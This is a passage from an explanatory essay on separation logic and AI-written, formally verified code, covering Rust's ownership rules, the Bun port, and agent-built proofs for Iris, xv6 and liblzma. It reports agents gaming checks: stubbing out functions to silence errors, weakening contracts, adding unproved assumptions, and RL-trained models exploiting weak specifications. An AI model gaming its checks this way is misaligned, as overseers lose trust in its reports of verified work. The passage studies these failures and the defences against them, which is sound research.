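The rule for assigning blame is a convention, and it doesn't clearly decide the null pointer case. The generated function assumed valid data and the caller passed a null pointer, so a fix in either would be reasonable. A written precondition would have established in advance which one was at fault.

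SILC blocked every bug that Pulse had proved, but did nothing about the bugs that Pulse missed and the researchers found by hand. For this reason, SILC dealt with only about three quarters of the faulty OpenSSL versions among the 53 functions with no known bug. So a clean report from a bug finder is weak evidence that code is safe.

### Choosing programs that are easy to prove

SynVer, a system by Mukherjee and colleagues, prompts a model to write a C function and then tries to prove the function correct in the Verified Software Toolchain, a separation logic for C inside the proof assistant Rocq. The user provides the function's header, its contract, an English description and two input-output examples.

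SynVer makes proofs easier by restricting what the model may write. The program may not contain loops, because someone would have to invent an invariant for each one (a claim that stays true on every pass). A recursive function can reuse its own contract instead. The program also may not call helper functions that lack contracts. If the model breaks either restriction, or the code doesn't compile, SynVer reports the problem to the model and prompts it again.

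The 2024 version of SynVer used GPT-4o on 48 small tasks, such as swapping two numbers, copying a list or inserting into a search tree. Its automatic proof procedure completed the proofs for 41 and left the rest to a person. It proved 21 of the 23 tasks with pointers, lists and trees. Frama-C, a leading C verifier that doesn't use separation logic, proved 4 of those when given only the contracts, though it did slightly better than SynVer on simple arithmetic and arrays. An October 2025 revision used GPT-5 mini to write both programs and proofs, and fully verified 34 of the 48 tasks. The totals aren't directly comparable because both the model and the proof procedure changed.

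SynVer asked for a search tree in which every node leans the same way, and GPT-4o inserted the numbers without sorting them first. The program was memory-safe but wrong, and its proof failed. A hint that the numbers might be in any order didn't help. The model produced a correct program only after the prompt told it to sort them.

The ban on loops can also make a program run out of stack, the memory reserved for function calls. The recursive version of append makes one nested call for each node of the first list, so a list with a million nodes may exhaust the stack. The proof doesn't rule this out because the contract covers only the heap.

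### Newer models in real projects

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are long out of date, and SynVer's tasks are textbook exercises. More recent benchmarks have coding agents work on large C and C++ projects, but they test the resulting code instead of proving it correct.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 105 cases where a human programmer introduced a memory bug, in changes averaging 42.5 lines. An agent received the project as it stood just before the mistake and a description of the feature to add, with no mention of security. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a correct and secure change in 23.8% of cases. The other 76.2% includes changes that didn't work and changes that an automatic scanner flagged as suspicious, so it isn't a rate of memory bugs.

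*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to separate code that doesn't work from code that works but is insecure. In each of its 318 tasks, drawn from 27 projects, a model or agent had to replace a security-sensitive piece of code that had been removed from a function. The best agent, OpenHands with OpenAI's o3, passed the project's own tests on 76.4% of tasks, and both those tests and a security test on 53.5%. So about 30% of the code that worked still had the memory bug. Agents did much better than models working alone, mostly because more of their code worked. Their gain in security was smaller.

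The security test ran each program on a single input known to crash the original buggy code. A program that passes may still crash on another input, so 53.5% is an upper limit on the share that was safe. A proof would cover every input the contract allows, but these projects have no contracts, so someone would have to write them for code deep inside each project.

Fault rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Broken by Default* reports faults in 67% of answers to prompts about memory allocation and 87% of those about integer arithmetic, largely because models left out overflow checks like the one missing from the malloc line above. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) found security defects in 49% of programs from CodeLlama 7B, a small, old model. Feedback from analysis tools, together with examples of earlier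 repairs, cut this to 19%.

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on all of these tests. But in the 2025 results, agents good enough to work in real projects still made ordinary memory mistakes, which the projects' own tests often missed.

### Ownership in Rust

The compiler for the programming language Rust makes a similar check. Each value has one owner. Passing a value to another function normally hands over ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use by the old owner. A function can also borrow a value through a reference. At any time, a value can have either any number of shared references, which can only read it, or one exclusive reference, which can also change it. No reference may outlive the value. In the terms of separation logic, an owner has a whole claim, shared references have fractions of it, and an exclusive reference has the whole claim until the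 borrowing ends.

Most of the faults in drop_second become compiler errors in Rust. A program can't use or free a value after giving it away, so append(h, h) fails because passing h as the first argument already gives it away. Ordinary references can't be null, and the compiler rejects data races. Unless the compiler can prove that an array index is in range, the program checks it while running and stops if it is out of range. Rust frees a value automatically when its owner goes out of scope, which prevents most leaks, but safe code may still leak memory on purpose or through values that refer to each other in a cycle.

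The programmer gets all this from type declarations, without writing a proof, but the compiler accepts only a limited set of patterns. It rejects a plain doubly linked list, for example, because two neighbours point to each node. Code that needs such patterns, or calls a C library, goes into a block marked "unsafe", where the programmer may follow raw pointers. *KaPilot* (2026) explains that responsibility for safety then passes from the compiler to the programmer. The other compiler checks stay on, but the old faults can return. *MISRust* (2026) compared Rust with a set of C++ safety guidelines and found 69 that still apply. Programs can break 36 of those only in unsafe code.

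Separation logic is the reason to trust this arrangement. In RustBelt (2018), Ralf Jung and colleagues used a concurrent separation logic called Iris to prove that a simplified version of Rust's type system is sound. They translated each type into a claim about ownership and showed that well-typed safe code always satisfies those claims. A library that contains unsafe code needs its own proof that it satisfies the ownership claims for its type. If it does, safe programs can use it without losing the soundness guarantee.

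Most libraries have no such proof. Even the Rust standard library relies heavily on unsafe code, which its developers check mainly by testing. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and a large public effort to verify the library. The proofs so far cover some kinds of fault, such as out-of-bounds access and dangling pointers.

### The Bun port

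The largest public example of a model writing Rust is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun kept having use-after-free, double-free and leak bugs. The old code already went through memory-checking tools and round-the-clock fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it crash. These methods find a bug only after a test has reached it. Sumner wanted a compiler that would reject code with these bugs straight away.

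At one stage the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which about 64 copies of Claude worked through in parallel. Many concerned missing or mismatched code, not ownership, so the number doesn't measure memory bugs. Until Sumner changed the instructions, the agents also silenced some errors by replacing functions with empty stubs, which are memory-safe.

By July, about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines were inside unsafe blocks, which Sumner rounds to 4%. He reports that 78% of the blocks were a single line, typically a pointer from C++ or a call to a C library. The compiler's ownership rules therefore applied in full to about 96% of the Rust code. They didn't apply to the C and C++ in Bun, which included several large libraries and, before the port, about 20% of Bun's own code.

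The share of unsafe lines understates the risk, because a mistake in unsafe code can make nearby safe code fail. One bug in the port involved a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The Rust code owned the pipe and called a C library, libuv, to close it. Libuv keeps the pipe's address and finishes closing it later, when a callback frees the memory. But Rust freed the pipe as soon as its owner went out of scope, so libuv still held the address of freed memory, which the callback would then have freed again.

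The code compiled because the close function only borrowed the pipe, so the compiler treated the caller as still owning it. In separation logic, the correct contract is {pipe ↦ –} close(pipe) {emp}, which means that the caller gives up ownership of the pipe. With that contract, the proof would have failed because the automatic free needed ownership that the caller no longer had. A second copy of Claude, told to look for faults in the change, caught the bug before the merge. The fix was to leak the pipe deliberately so that Rust wouldn't free it.

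In another bug, the Zig code could write one place past the end of a table, and the Rust translation kept the mistake. A wrong constant in the port then caused real projects to trigger it. Rust's bounds check crashed the program before the write could corrupt memory. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux had such checks turned off, so the write would have overwritten whatever came next. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

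An AI-generated review, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge. It estimated that programmers could replace about 9,300 with safe code but would have to keep about 4,000. It also flagged functions declared safe that safe callers could use to corrupt memory. These matter more than the count, because the compiler trusts the declaration when it checks every caller.

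Bun's developers now test a growing part of the code with Miri, an interpreter that detects violations of Rust's memory rules as a program runs. *Crustify* (2026) notes that Miri is orders of magnitude slower than normal execution and doesn't check the foreign code a program calls. Bun also uses AddressSanitizer, which can follow memory errors from Rust into C, but only on paths that a test runs, and it doesn't check Rust's rules about references. A bug like the one with the pipe crosses between Rust and C, so these tools can find it only if a test closes a pipe in the right way and waits for the callback.

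## Can models write the specifications and proofs that the check needs?

Tools like Miri and AddressSanitizer find a memory fault only if a test triggers it. A proof covers every run, but the prover needs a contract for each function, and usually much more guidance if the function handles a data structure. Experts have mostly written this guidance by hand, which is a large part of why few programs have proofs.

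### What the prover needs besides the code

Lee's prover works from a fixed list of cells. That doesn't work for a function that takes a linked list, because the code has to handle lists of any length. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with append_tail, a C function that adds a node to the end of a list. The function has 16 lines of code, and VeriFast, a verifier that uses separation logic, needs another 34 lines of specification to prove it.

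The core of the function is a loop that walks to the last node:

```c
node curr = head;
while (curr->next != 0) {
    curr = curr->next;
}
curr->next = new_node;
```

To describe a list of any length in one formula, the proof needs a recursive predicate, which is a claim whose definition refers to itself. Write lseg(a, b) for the part of a list from node a up to, but not including, node b:

> lseg(a, b) is true if a = b and the heap is empty, or if a ≠ b and a ↦ (v, n) * lseg(n, b) for some v and n.

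The whole list is lseg(head, 0), because the last node holds the null address 0. The stars keep all the nodes distinct, so the list can't loop back on itself.

VeriFast doesn't reliably unfold such definitions by itself. Before the code can read head->next, the proof has to "open" lseg(head, 0), which replaces it with a claim on the first node and a claim on the rest. Later the proof has to "close" the pieces back into a segment.

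The loop also needs an invariant:

> lseg(head, curr) * curr ↦ (v, n) * lseg(n, 0)

The loop invariant splits the list into the nodes already passed, the current node and the nodes ahead. The loop never goes back to the nodes it has passed, but the invariant has to include them. Otherwise, ownership of those nodes would be missing from the proof when the function returns the list.

Each time the loop moves forward, the old current node joins the nodes behind it. If tmp is the old node, the proof must turn lseg(head, tmp) * lseg(tmp, curr) into lseg(head, curr). That looks obvious, but it takes an induction on the length of the first segment, which VeriFast won't do unaided. Someone has to state and prove a lemma:

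> From lseg(x, y) * lseg(y, z) * lseg(z, 0), infer lseg(x, z) * lseg(z, 0).

The lemma is false without the third segment, lseg(z, 0). If z were a node in the middle of the first segment, the nodes would form a loop, and lseg(x, z) would stop at z and leave out the rest. The third segment rules this out because it requires z to be either null or a node in a separate part of the heap.

All this work proves only that append_tail turns a list into a list. The contract doesn't require the new value to be in it.

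### One attempt, no feedback

Fan and colleagues tested whether models could write specifications and proofs for 303 C functions. Most came from VeriFast's public repository, but the researchers wrote 45 themselves so that no model could have seen them. They gave three models each function in three versions, one with an English description, one with a formal contract, and one with a fuller contract that included details such as limits on integers. The models had one attempt at each version and saw no error messages. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs (31.4%).

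| Kind of function | All three | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple use of the heap | 51.2% | 54.1% | 51.0% | 48.6% |
| Recursive predicates | 30.9% | 42.0% | 28.9% | 21.9% |
| Concurrency | 12.3% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 11.4% | 21.4% | 9.4% | 3.4% |

Starting from the fuller contracts instead of English descriptions raised the success rate from 24.6% to 39.9%. The experiment cost between $171 and $233 per model, or about 19 to 26 cents per output.

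The models seem to have had more trouble with the prover than with the programs. Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and counted 1,652 errors. In about half of these, the proof reached a step without the heap permission it needed, often because the model had left out an open, a close or a lemma. VeriFast has an option that adds simple opens and closes automatically, which would have fixed 39% of the errors of that kind. Only 6% of all the errors were claims that were logically wrong or too weak. The sample favoured functions with low success rates, so these shares describe difficult cases.

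The models could also edit the code and the contracts. They changed what the code did in 9% of outputs and weakened the contract in 4%. The 31.4% is the share that VeriFast accepted, so it may include some of these outputs.

### Agents that can run the prover

These three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of them could try again after a failure. A coding agent can run the prover, read the error and revise the proof. Three projects in 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Code this way, mainly with the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq).

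*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) introduces a system called Aria and uses it to write new proofs for Iris, the concurrent separation logic behind RustBelt. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, MIT, 2026) verifies a small operating system called xv6. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) verifies parts of the decoder in liblzma, a widely used compression library.

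| Project | Who wrote the specification | What Rocq checked | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aria | The developers of Iris and RustBelt, before the project began | A proof of each lemma as stated | About 380 hours of model time for the core of Iris |
| xv6 | Two researchers set the plan and the main theorem; agents wrote many of the function contracts | One theorem about the whole system | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers |
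| liblzma | People wrote or approved every contract | Each function against its own contract | 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days for the largest function; no figure in money |

Rocq checks every finished proof, so the agents can't get an invalid one accepted. But an agent that edits files freely might drop a hard lemma, prove a weaker version, or use "admit", a command that makes Rocq skip the missing proof. Aria therefore rejects any attempt where the target lemma is missing, altered or unproved.

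### Had the model seen the proofs before?

Aria deletes the proof of a lemma, keeps the statement and prompts Claude Opus 4.7 to write a new proof. If Rocq rejects it, Aria sends back the line that failed, the error message and what remained to be proved, and the agent can retry up to thirty times. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, 79% of them at the first attempt. The hardest took 4.7 hours. Most of these lemmas are about the logic itself, but Aria also proved all 217 lemmas that Kan and colleagues selected from RustBelt. Those lemmas concern Rust libraries such as Mutex, a lock that lets only one thread at a time access shared data.

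Iris has been public for about a decade, so the model's training data very likely included many of the original proofs. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the network and the project's version history, which stopped the agent from looking the proofs up. They also argue that the model didn't reproduce memorized proofs, because its proofs differ from the originals except in trivial one-line cases. That is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but the model could still have taken the main idea of a proof from its training data and written it out differently.

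A further test used 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, another proof assistant. No Lean proofs of these lemmas existed. The agent proved all of them, 90% at the first attempt. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the agent could have adapted public Rocq proofs of the corresponding facts.

Exposure is unlikely to explain everything. Aria also proved all 318 theorems in reglang, a public library about regular languages, where earlier systems using language models had proved barely one in eight. And agents still fail on other public proofs. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed proofs from open-source concurrent Rust projects and asked four coding agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, to restore them. The agents filled 75–85% of the individual gaps, but restored only 29–47% of modules when all of a module's selected proofs were removed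 at once. They had only 20 minutes per task and might have done better with Aria's time limits.

The agent also had help that it wouldn't have on a new project. According to its logs, it often looked for similar lemmas nearby and adapted their proofs. And it never had to work out what to prove, because experts had spent years getting the statements right.

### An operating system in 102 days

The xv6 project began with neither of those advantages. Kaashoek and Zeldovich first had to build a version of separation logic that covers the hardware, including interrupts, memory translation and power failures. Because this framework was new, the model can't have memorised proofs written in it. They then had agents verify all 6,657 lines of the kernel, which MIT uses for teaching. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 331,000 of those lines and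 agents wrote the rest.

The main theorem limits what the system may print. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of errors. The theorem covers the kernel and several small programs, including the shell that reads the command. Like an ordinary triple, it doesn't require the system to finish, so a machine that prints nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 and typing the command.

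Nobody could review more than a million lines of agent-written Rocq, but the main theorem makes most of that review unnecessary. If an agent gives a function too weak a contract, the proof of any caller that needs the missing part fails. If no caller needs it, the weakness doesn't affect the main theorem, because the theorem's statement never mentions the function's contract. People still have to check the definitions that the statement uses, which come to about 4,600 lines, plus about 21,000 from the official model of the RISC-V processor.

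The hardware model is part of the trusted base, much like Lee's map of the workshop. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared it with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design. Their 77 tests exposed 35 discrepancies. In one, the model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich corrected the model and had to revise the disk driver's proofs to match.

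The project found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a user program. In one of them, the kernel had two routes for sending text to the serial port, one for user programs and one for its own messages. Each route had a valid proof, but joining the proofs with the separating conjunction gave a contradiction because both needed exclusive ownership of the port. If both routes sent text at once, they could overflow the port's buffer. Putting both behind a single lock fixed the code and the proof.

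The agents were much better at writing proofs than at deciding how to organise them. In the file system, they described each operation by its effect on raw disk blocks, and the contracts became so long and fragile that the work stalled. The agents finished the proofs after the researchers made them define files and directories first. Agents also had trouble deciding which part of a concurrent program should own which memory, but they could usually do the rest once a person had decided that.

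The agents sometimes took shortcuts. Early on, they changed a function's contract to make its proof easier, so the researchers put contracts and proofs in separate files. One agent, stuck on a function with a bug that nobody had found yet, edited the kernel and added an unproved assumption to get past it.

A more serious problem went unnoticed for longer. A theorem about recovery from crashes assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents, so it proved nothing about whether a user's files would survive. An agent had noted this in a long list of minor details in the project notes, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked whether the work was all finished. In the final theorem, the disk keeps its contents across reboots.

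Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. The $3,000 in the table doesn't include their time, which was probably worth far more. Keeping the proofs up to date took little work by comparison. When the kernel's code changed, agents took a median of 35 minutes to repair everything that depended on it.

### A compression library with approved contracts

The liblzma proofs don't combine into a single theorem about the whole library. Shlyakhtun and colleagues proved 22 decoder functions and five supporting ones, each against its own contract. Each proof assumes that the contracts of the functions it calls are correct, and the proofs don't guarantee that all the contracts fit together. A bad contract could therefore go unnoticed, whereas in xv6 the main theorem would expose it or make it irrelevant. Human review of each contract is therefore more important for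 liblzma.

Agents were allowed to write proofs and add helper lemmas, but not to change a definition, a theorem or a contract. If an agent found that a goal couldn't be proved, it had to stop, explain why and propose a correction for a person to approve.

One such proposal concerned a loop invariant. The decoder processes data in chunks and can pause partway through one when its input runs out. It records which phase comes next and how far it has set up an inner decoder. An agent needed to show that the next phase is never "copy" while the inner decoder is only half set up, but the invariant allowed that combination, so the proof was stuck. The agent traced the C code and found that only compressed chunks leave the inner decoder half set up, and the copy phase is used only for uncompressed ones.

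It proposed a stronger invariant that excluded the combination. The person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved it. Agents then proved the new clause at the nine places in the code that had to establish it.

Rocq would have caught a mistake in that change, because a proof has to show that the loop invariant holds at the start and after every pass. A mistaken change to a precondition is harder to catch. Strengthening a precondition requires the function's callers to guarantee more, and people may miss the mistake if they haven't verified the callers.

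The project's largest proof shows why preconditions need attention. If someone calls the decoder with no input, the C code adds zero to a null pointer and subtracts one null pointer from another, both of which the C standard leaves undefined. The verification exposed this fault, which is still in the library. The proof is nonetheless correct, because the precondition for the main decoding function, lzma_decode, excludes the call that causes the fault.

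The proof covers only a modified copy of the code, because the team rewrote the jumps in lzma_decode that the Verified Software Toolchain doesn't support. The result doesn't apply to the published library unless someone shows that the two versions behave the same.

In the modified version, lzma_decode has 338 lines and its proof has 183,268. Much of the difference comes from a macro (shorthand that the compiler replaces with longer code) that saves the decoder's state before a pause. The compiler inserts this code 32 times, and each time the proof has to show that the saved state is valid. The agents also repeated themselves. In the files that hold most of the proof, about 42% of the lines belong to blocks that appear word for word in more than one place.

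Specifications written by people can be wrong too. Before starting the main proofs, the team ran the real decoder and compared each call with their mathematical model of it, which led them to make six corrections to the model. Otherwise, agents might have spent weeks trying to prove that correct code matched an incorrect description.

Shlyakhtun and colleagues didn't record how many hours people spent on the project, and they had no human-only version to compare it with. So the project shows that agents can build proofs of this size, but not how much labour they save.

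### Contracts inferred from existing code

Reviewing 27 contracts is manageable, but a large company may have hundreds of thousands of functions without contracts. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026) describes Spec-Agent, a tool developed at Bloomberg for writing them automatically. A model reads a C++ function and its comments and proposes a precondition and a postcondition. Spec-Agent turns these into run-time checks and fuzzes the function, using input generators that a coding agent builds from the project's existing tests. If an input violates the contract, Spec-Agent gives that input to the model, which tries again.

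Suresh and colleagues tried this on 651 functions from BDE, a set of basic C++ libraries, and 508 from BlazingMQ, a message-queue system. With the best model, 85.9% of the BDE functions and 77.7% of the BlazingMQ functions got a contract that passed. Most of the other attempts failed to compile. The model calls for BDE cost about $4, compared with $41 for Claude Opus 4.6 working through Claude Code, which reached 81.5%.

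Of the contracts that passed, 5.8% for BDE and 16.9% for BlazingMQ were trivial, meaning they reduced to "true" and ruled nothing out. Excluding them lowers the success rates to about 81% and 65%.

Other contracts are not technically trivial but are almost as weak. The postcondition for parseUnsignedInt, which reads a whole number from text, requires only that the function return either success or failure and places no condition on the number. Separation logic is also less common than the system's name suggests. In the configuration for which Suresh and colleagues give a breakdown, only 65 of the 554 passing BDE contracts used it.

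A contract that passes fuzzing may still be wrong, because the fuzzer tries only some of the possible inputs. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. Fuzzers are more likely to find faults when they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss a fault that depends on one particular value. Suresh and colleagues found that 8% of the BlazingMQ contracts that passed the project's own tests failed under fuzzing. More fuzzing might reject others.

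The run-time check also leaves out part of what a triple guarantees. It tests what certain cells contain and whether they overlap, but not whether the function touches any other memory. One published contract, for a function that prints a value to an output stream, has only "true" as its precondition. Read as a separation-logic triple, the contract is false because the precondition doesn't provide the memory that the function writes to. The triple {true} [x] := 7 {true} is false for the same reason. Two experts who reviewed a sample of 100 contracts per project found no incorrect ones, so they were apparently judging whether each contract described the function's results. A prover would need the missing ownership claims before it could use the frame rule.

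Even a contract that is true for every input may describe a bug. Suppose drop_second, the function from the previous section that removes a node from a list, never frees the node. A contract inferred from that code could be:

> {a ↦ (v, b) * b ↦ (w, c)} drop_second(a) {a ↦ (v, c) * b ↦ (w, c)}

This accurately describes the leak. No fuzzer could find a counterexample, and a prover would accept the faulty function. If a programmer fixed the leak, the prover would reject the corrected version because it no longer returns ownership of node b.

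Comments can help, because they may describe what the programmer intended. But Spec-Agent treats every counterexample as evidence against the contract. If the model writes a correct contract from the comments and the code violates it, the system requests a different contract and could discard the evidence of the bug. A safer design would show the disagreement to a person, who could change either the contract or the code.

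That decision mattered in the xv6 project. The kernel's kill function takes the number of the process to stop. When a program called kill(0), the function marked an unused slot in the process table, and some later process would die as soon as it started. This didn't violate any of the kernel's internal safety rules. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it while specifying the system calls, because an accurate contract for kill would have had to include this behaviour. They changed the code so that kill(0) does nothing.

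## What can be wrong with generated code whose proof is correct?

A correct proof shows that code meets its contract. Useless or harmful code can also meet a weak contract, and the verifier will accept it as readily as the code the user wanted.

### A list function that does nothing

Suppose a model has to write append_value(head, v), a C function that should add the value v to the end of a linked list and return the first node. Like the contract for append_tail in the previous section, this one requires only that the function take a list and return a list. With r for the returned address, it is:

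> {list(head)} r = append_value(head, v) {list(r)}

The body `return head;` satisfies this contract. Since r equals head, the list in the precondition is also the list that the postcondition requires. The function is memory-safe and has no leaks, but it doesn't append anything. A body that frees every node and returns null also satisfies the contract, because null represents an empty list.

To exclude these bodies, the contract has to describe what the list contains. Write list(x, s) for a list at x that holds the sequence of values s, and s ++ [v] for s followed by v. The precondition becomes list(head, s), and the postcondition can then be made stronger in steps:

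| The returned list must hold | Wrong code this excludes | Wrong code it still accepts | Extra work in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more value than s | `return head`, or freeing the list | Adding a node that contains 0 | The loop invariant has to count nodes |
| The values of s and v, in any order | Adding the wrong value | Putting v at the front | The prover has to reason about collections of values |
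| Exactly s ++ [v] | Putting v in the wrong place | A loop that never ends | The lemma that joins two list segments has to join their sequences too |

The last contract also rules out the fastest implementation, which puts v at the front without walking the list, even if no caller depends on the order.

Memory can run out, so a realistic contract needs a case for failure. Suppose the function also sets a flag, ok, and the contract requires that either ok is 1 and the list holds s ++ [v], or ok is 0 and the list still holds s. The useless body now verifies again if it sets ok to 0 before returning head. The xv6 theorem has a similar gap because it accepts certain error messages in place of the right output.

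### Code that never finishes

The body `while (1);` satisfies every contract above, because an ordinary triple guarantees nothing about runs that don't end. Reynolds's total triple also requires the code to terminate. For each loop, the proof has to supply a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. In append_value, this can be the number of nodes after the current one, which must eventually reach zero because the list is finite.

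Operating systems and servers are supposed to run forever, so they need a guarantee of progress rather than termination, such as every request eventually getting an answer. Suppose two threads each hold a lock and wait for the other's lock. They will never answer a request, but neither thread faults, so ordinary concurrent separation logic accepts the program.

Extensions called liveness logics can rule this out. In one common approach, a thread that takes a lock has an obligation to release it, and the proof must show that it will. The programmer also ranks the locks, and threads must take them in that order so that they can't wait for each other in a circle. The proof has to assume that the scheduler eventually runs every thread. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that their xv6 proof doesn't yet cover liveness.

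### Secrets in memory that a program owns

Ownership determines who may read a cell, but not what the cell contains. Suppose a kernel takes a page of memory from one program and gives it to another without clearing it. The second program owns the page, so it may read any passwords left there. If the allocator's contract is {emp} r = alloc() {r ↦ –}, it doesn't specify the contents, and every proof succeeds. Changing the postcondition to r ↦ 0 stops this leak without any new logic.

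Other leaks are harder to express. Suppose a program prints 1 if the first digit of a PIN is above 5 and 0 otherwise. To show that it leaks, we have to compare two runs with different PINs, but an ordinary triple describes one run at a time.

Relational logics prove claims about pairs of runs. The usual claim is that if two runs start with the same public data, they produce the same public output, whatever the secrets are. Someone has to label the inputs and outputs as public or secret and allow exceptions, since a login screen must reveal whether a password was correct. The xv6 proof doesn't cover this property either.

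A program can also leak secrets through its running time. A proof can rule this out only if its hardware model includes what an attacker can measure. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying RISC-V processors, describes both the instructions and their leakage in a contract of about 700 lines. That contract remains part of the trusted base.

### Time and memory as resources

Suppose append_value starts again from the head of the list each time it needs to reach the next node. On a list of 1,000 nodes, it takes about 500,000 steps instead of about 1,000. The result is right, so the ordinary proof succeeds.

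Time credits let a contract limit the number of steps. The assertion $n represents the right to take n steps. Credits split like memory, so $5 is equivalent to $2 * $3, and each function call or pass through a loop uses up one credit. The precondition for append_value could be list(head, s) * $(|s| + 1), where |s| is the length of s. The slow version runs out of credits, so its proof fails. A program with a fixed number of credits must also stop, so the same proof establishes termination.

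Time credits add arithmetic to every contract and loop invariant. They count steps, not seconds, so proving that code meets a real-time deadline also requires a model of the processor.

Memory credits work in much the same way, except that freeing a cell returns its credit. They would also fix the contract that uses the ok flag. If the precondition includes a credit for one node, and the system has reserved that memory, allocation can't fail. The contract can then drop the failure case that allowed the useless body to pass verification.

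### Training a model to pass the verifier

None of these extensions helps if the contract omits the property the user cares about. This is a particular problem when training rewards a model for verified code, because the model can easily earn reward by exploiting any gap in the contract.

Tan calls this specification hacking in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis from May 2026. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 618 tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task had an English description, a contract and an empty function body. The model wrote eight answers to each task, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

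An answer scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. Answers also scored 0 if they changed the contract, assumed something false or switched off verification. On 265 other tasks, the average score rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Compiling alone earned some credit, so between 53% and 58% of answers verified at the peak.

Tan then examined the answers to five tasks that had been logged throughout training. They had become short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Tan describes three patterns:

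- **Weak contracts.** In a task about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote `result := 0`.
- **Contracts that contain the answer.** In a task about the area of a farm, the postcondition named a helper function that computed the required number. The model called the helper.
- **Credit for compiling.** Some answers settled into templates that compiled but didn't verify.

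Only the first of these produces verified code that is wrong. Calling the helper gives the farmer the right area if the helper is correct, so that task was a poor test of programming ability. In both cases the contract had the flaw before training began, so the checks for altered contracts had no alteration to detect.

To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark and kept 1,149. The 7B model was trained on most of these, and its score on the rest peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were also harder, so the lower scores don't measure how much of the earlier success was hollow. Five logged tasks are too few to estimate it.

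In a later run, the model had up to four attempts and could see the verifier's errors, and it solved 31.1% of the filtered test tasks. That run used a 30B model, so seeing the errors may not explain the result. Of 90 logged successes on test tasks, 87 came on the first attempt.

Dafny has programmers list the objects a method may change in a separate clause, instead of using separation logic, and an automatic solver checks the proof. But like verifiers based on separation logic, Dafny takes the contract as given, so `return head` would pass there too if the contract required only a list. Separation logic does limit the damage a weak contract can allow, because the code may access only memory it owns.

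### Rewarding stronger contracts

When a model writes the contract instead of the code, the easiest way to pass is to write one that any code satisfies, like some of those from Spec-Agent. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write contracts for finished Dafny programs. They gave a score of zero to empty contracts, such as "ensures true" or "requires false", and to any answer that added an assumption or changed the program.

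Those rules don't catch contracts that are merely weak, so SpecRL also tests each contract on wrong outputs. It runs the program and replaces the output with one that the program couldn't have produced. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the wrong outputs include 3, 14 and 100. A contract that requires only a result at least as large as every number in the list rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. Half of the maximum reward depends on the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. The same test would expose the first contract for append_value, which allows [1, 2] to stay unchanged when the function should add 3.

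On a set of longer programs, this training raised the share of wrong outputs rejected by a 7B model's contracts from 18.2% to 24.3% and nearly doubled the share of answers that verified, to 10.4%. Both figures are still low. In a test with a 1.5B model, Huang and colleagues stopped rewarding verification or requiring it before scoring the wrong outputs. The contracts then rejected more wrong outputs but verified less often than before the training.

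Like Spec-Agent, SpecRL treats the program's own behaviour as correct, so a bug in the program ends up in the highest-scoring contract.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model a fixed contract and penalise attempts to get around it. They used two verifiers, Dafny and Nagini. Nagini checks Python code using a permission system closely related to separation logic. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A proof that succeeds only because the model altered the contract scores between −1 and 0. If the model assumes what it was supposed to prove, it scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing.

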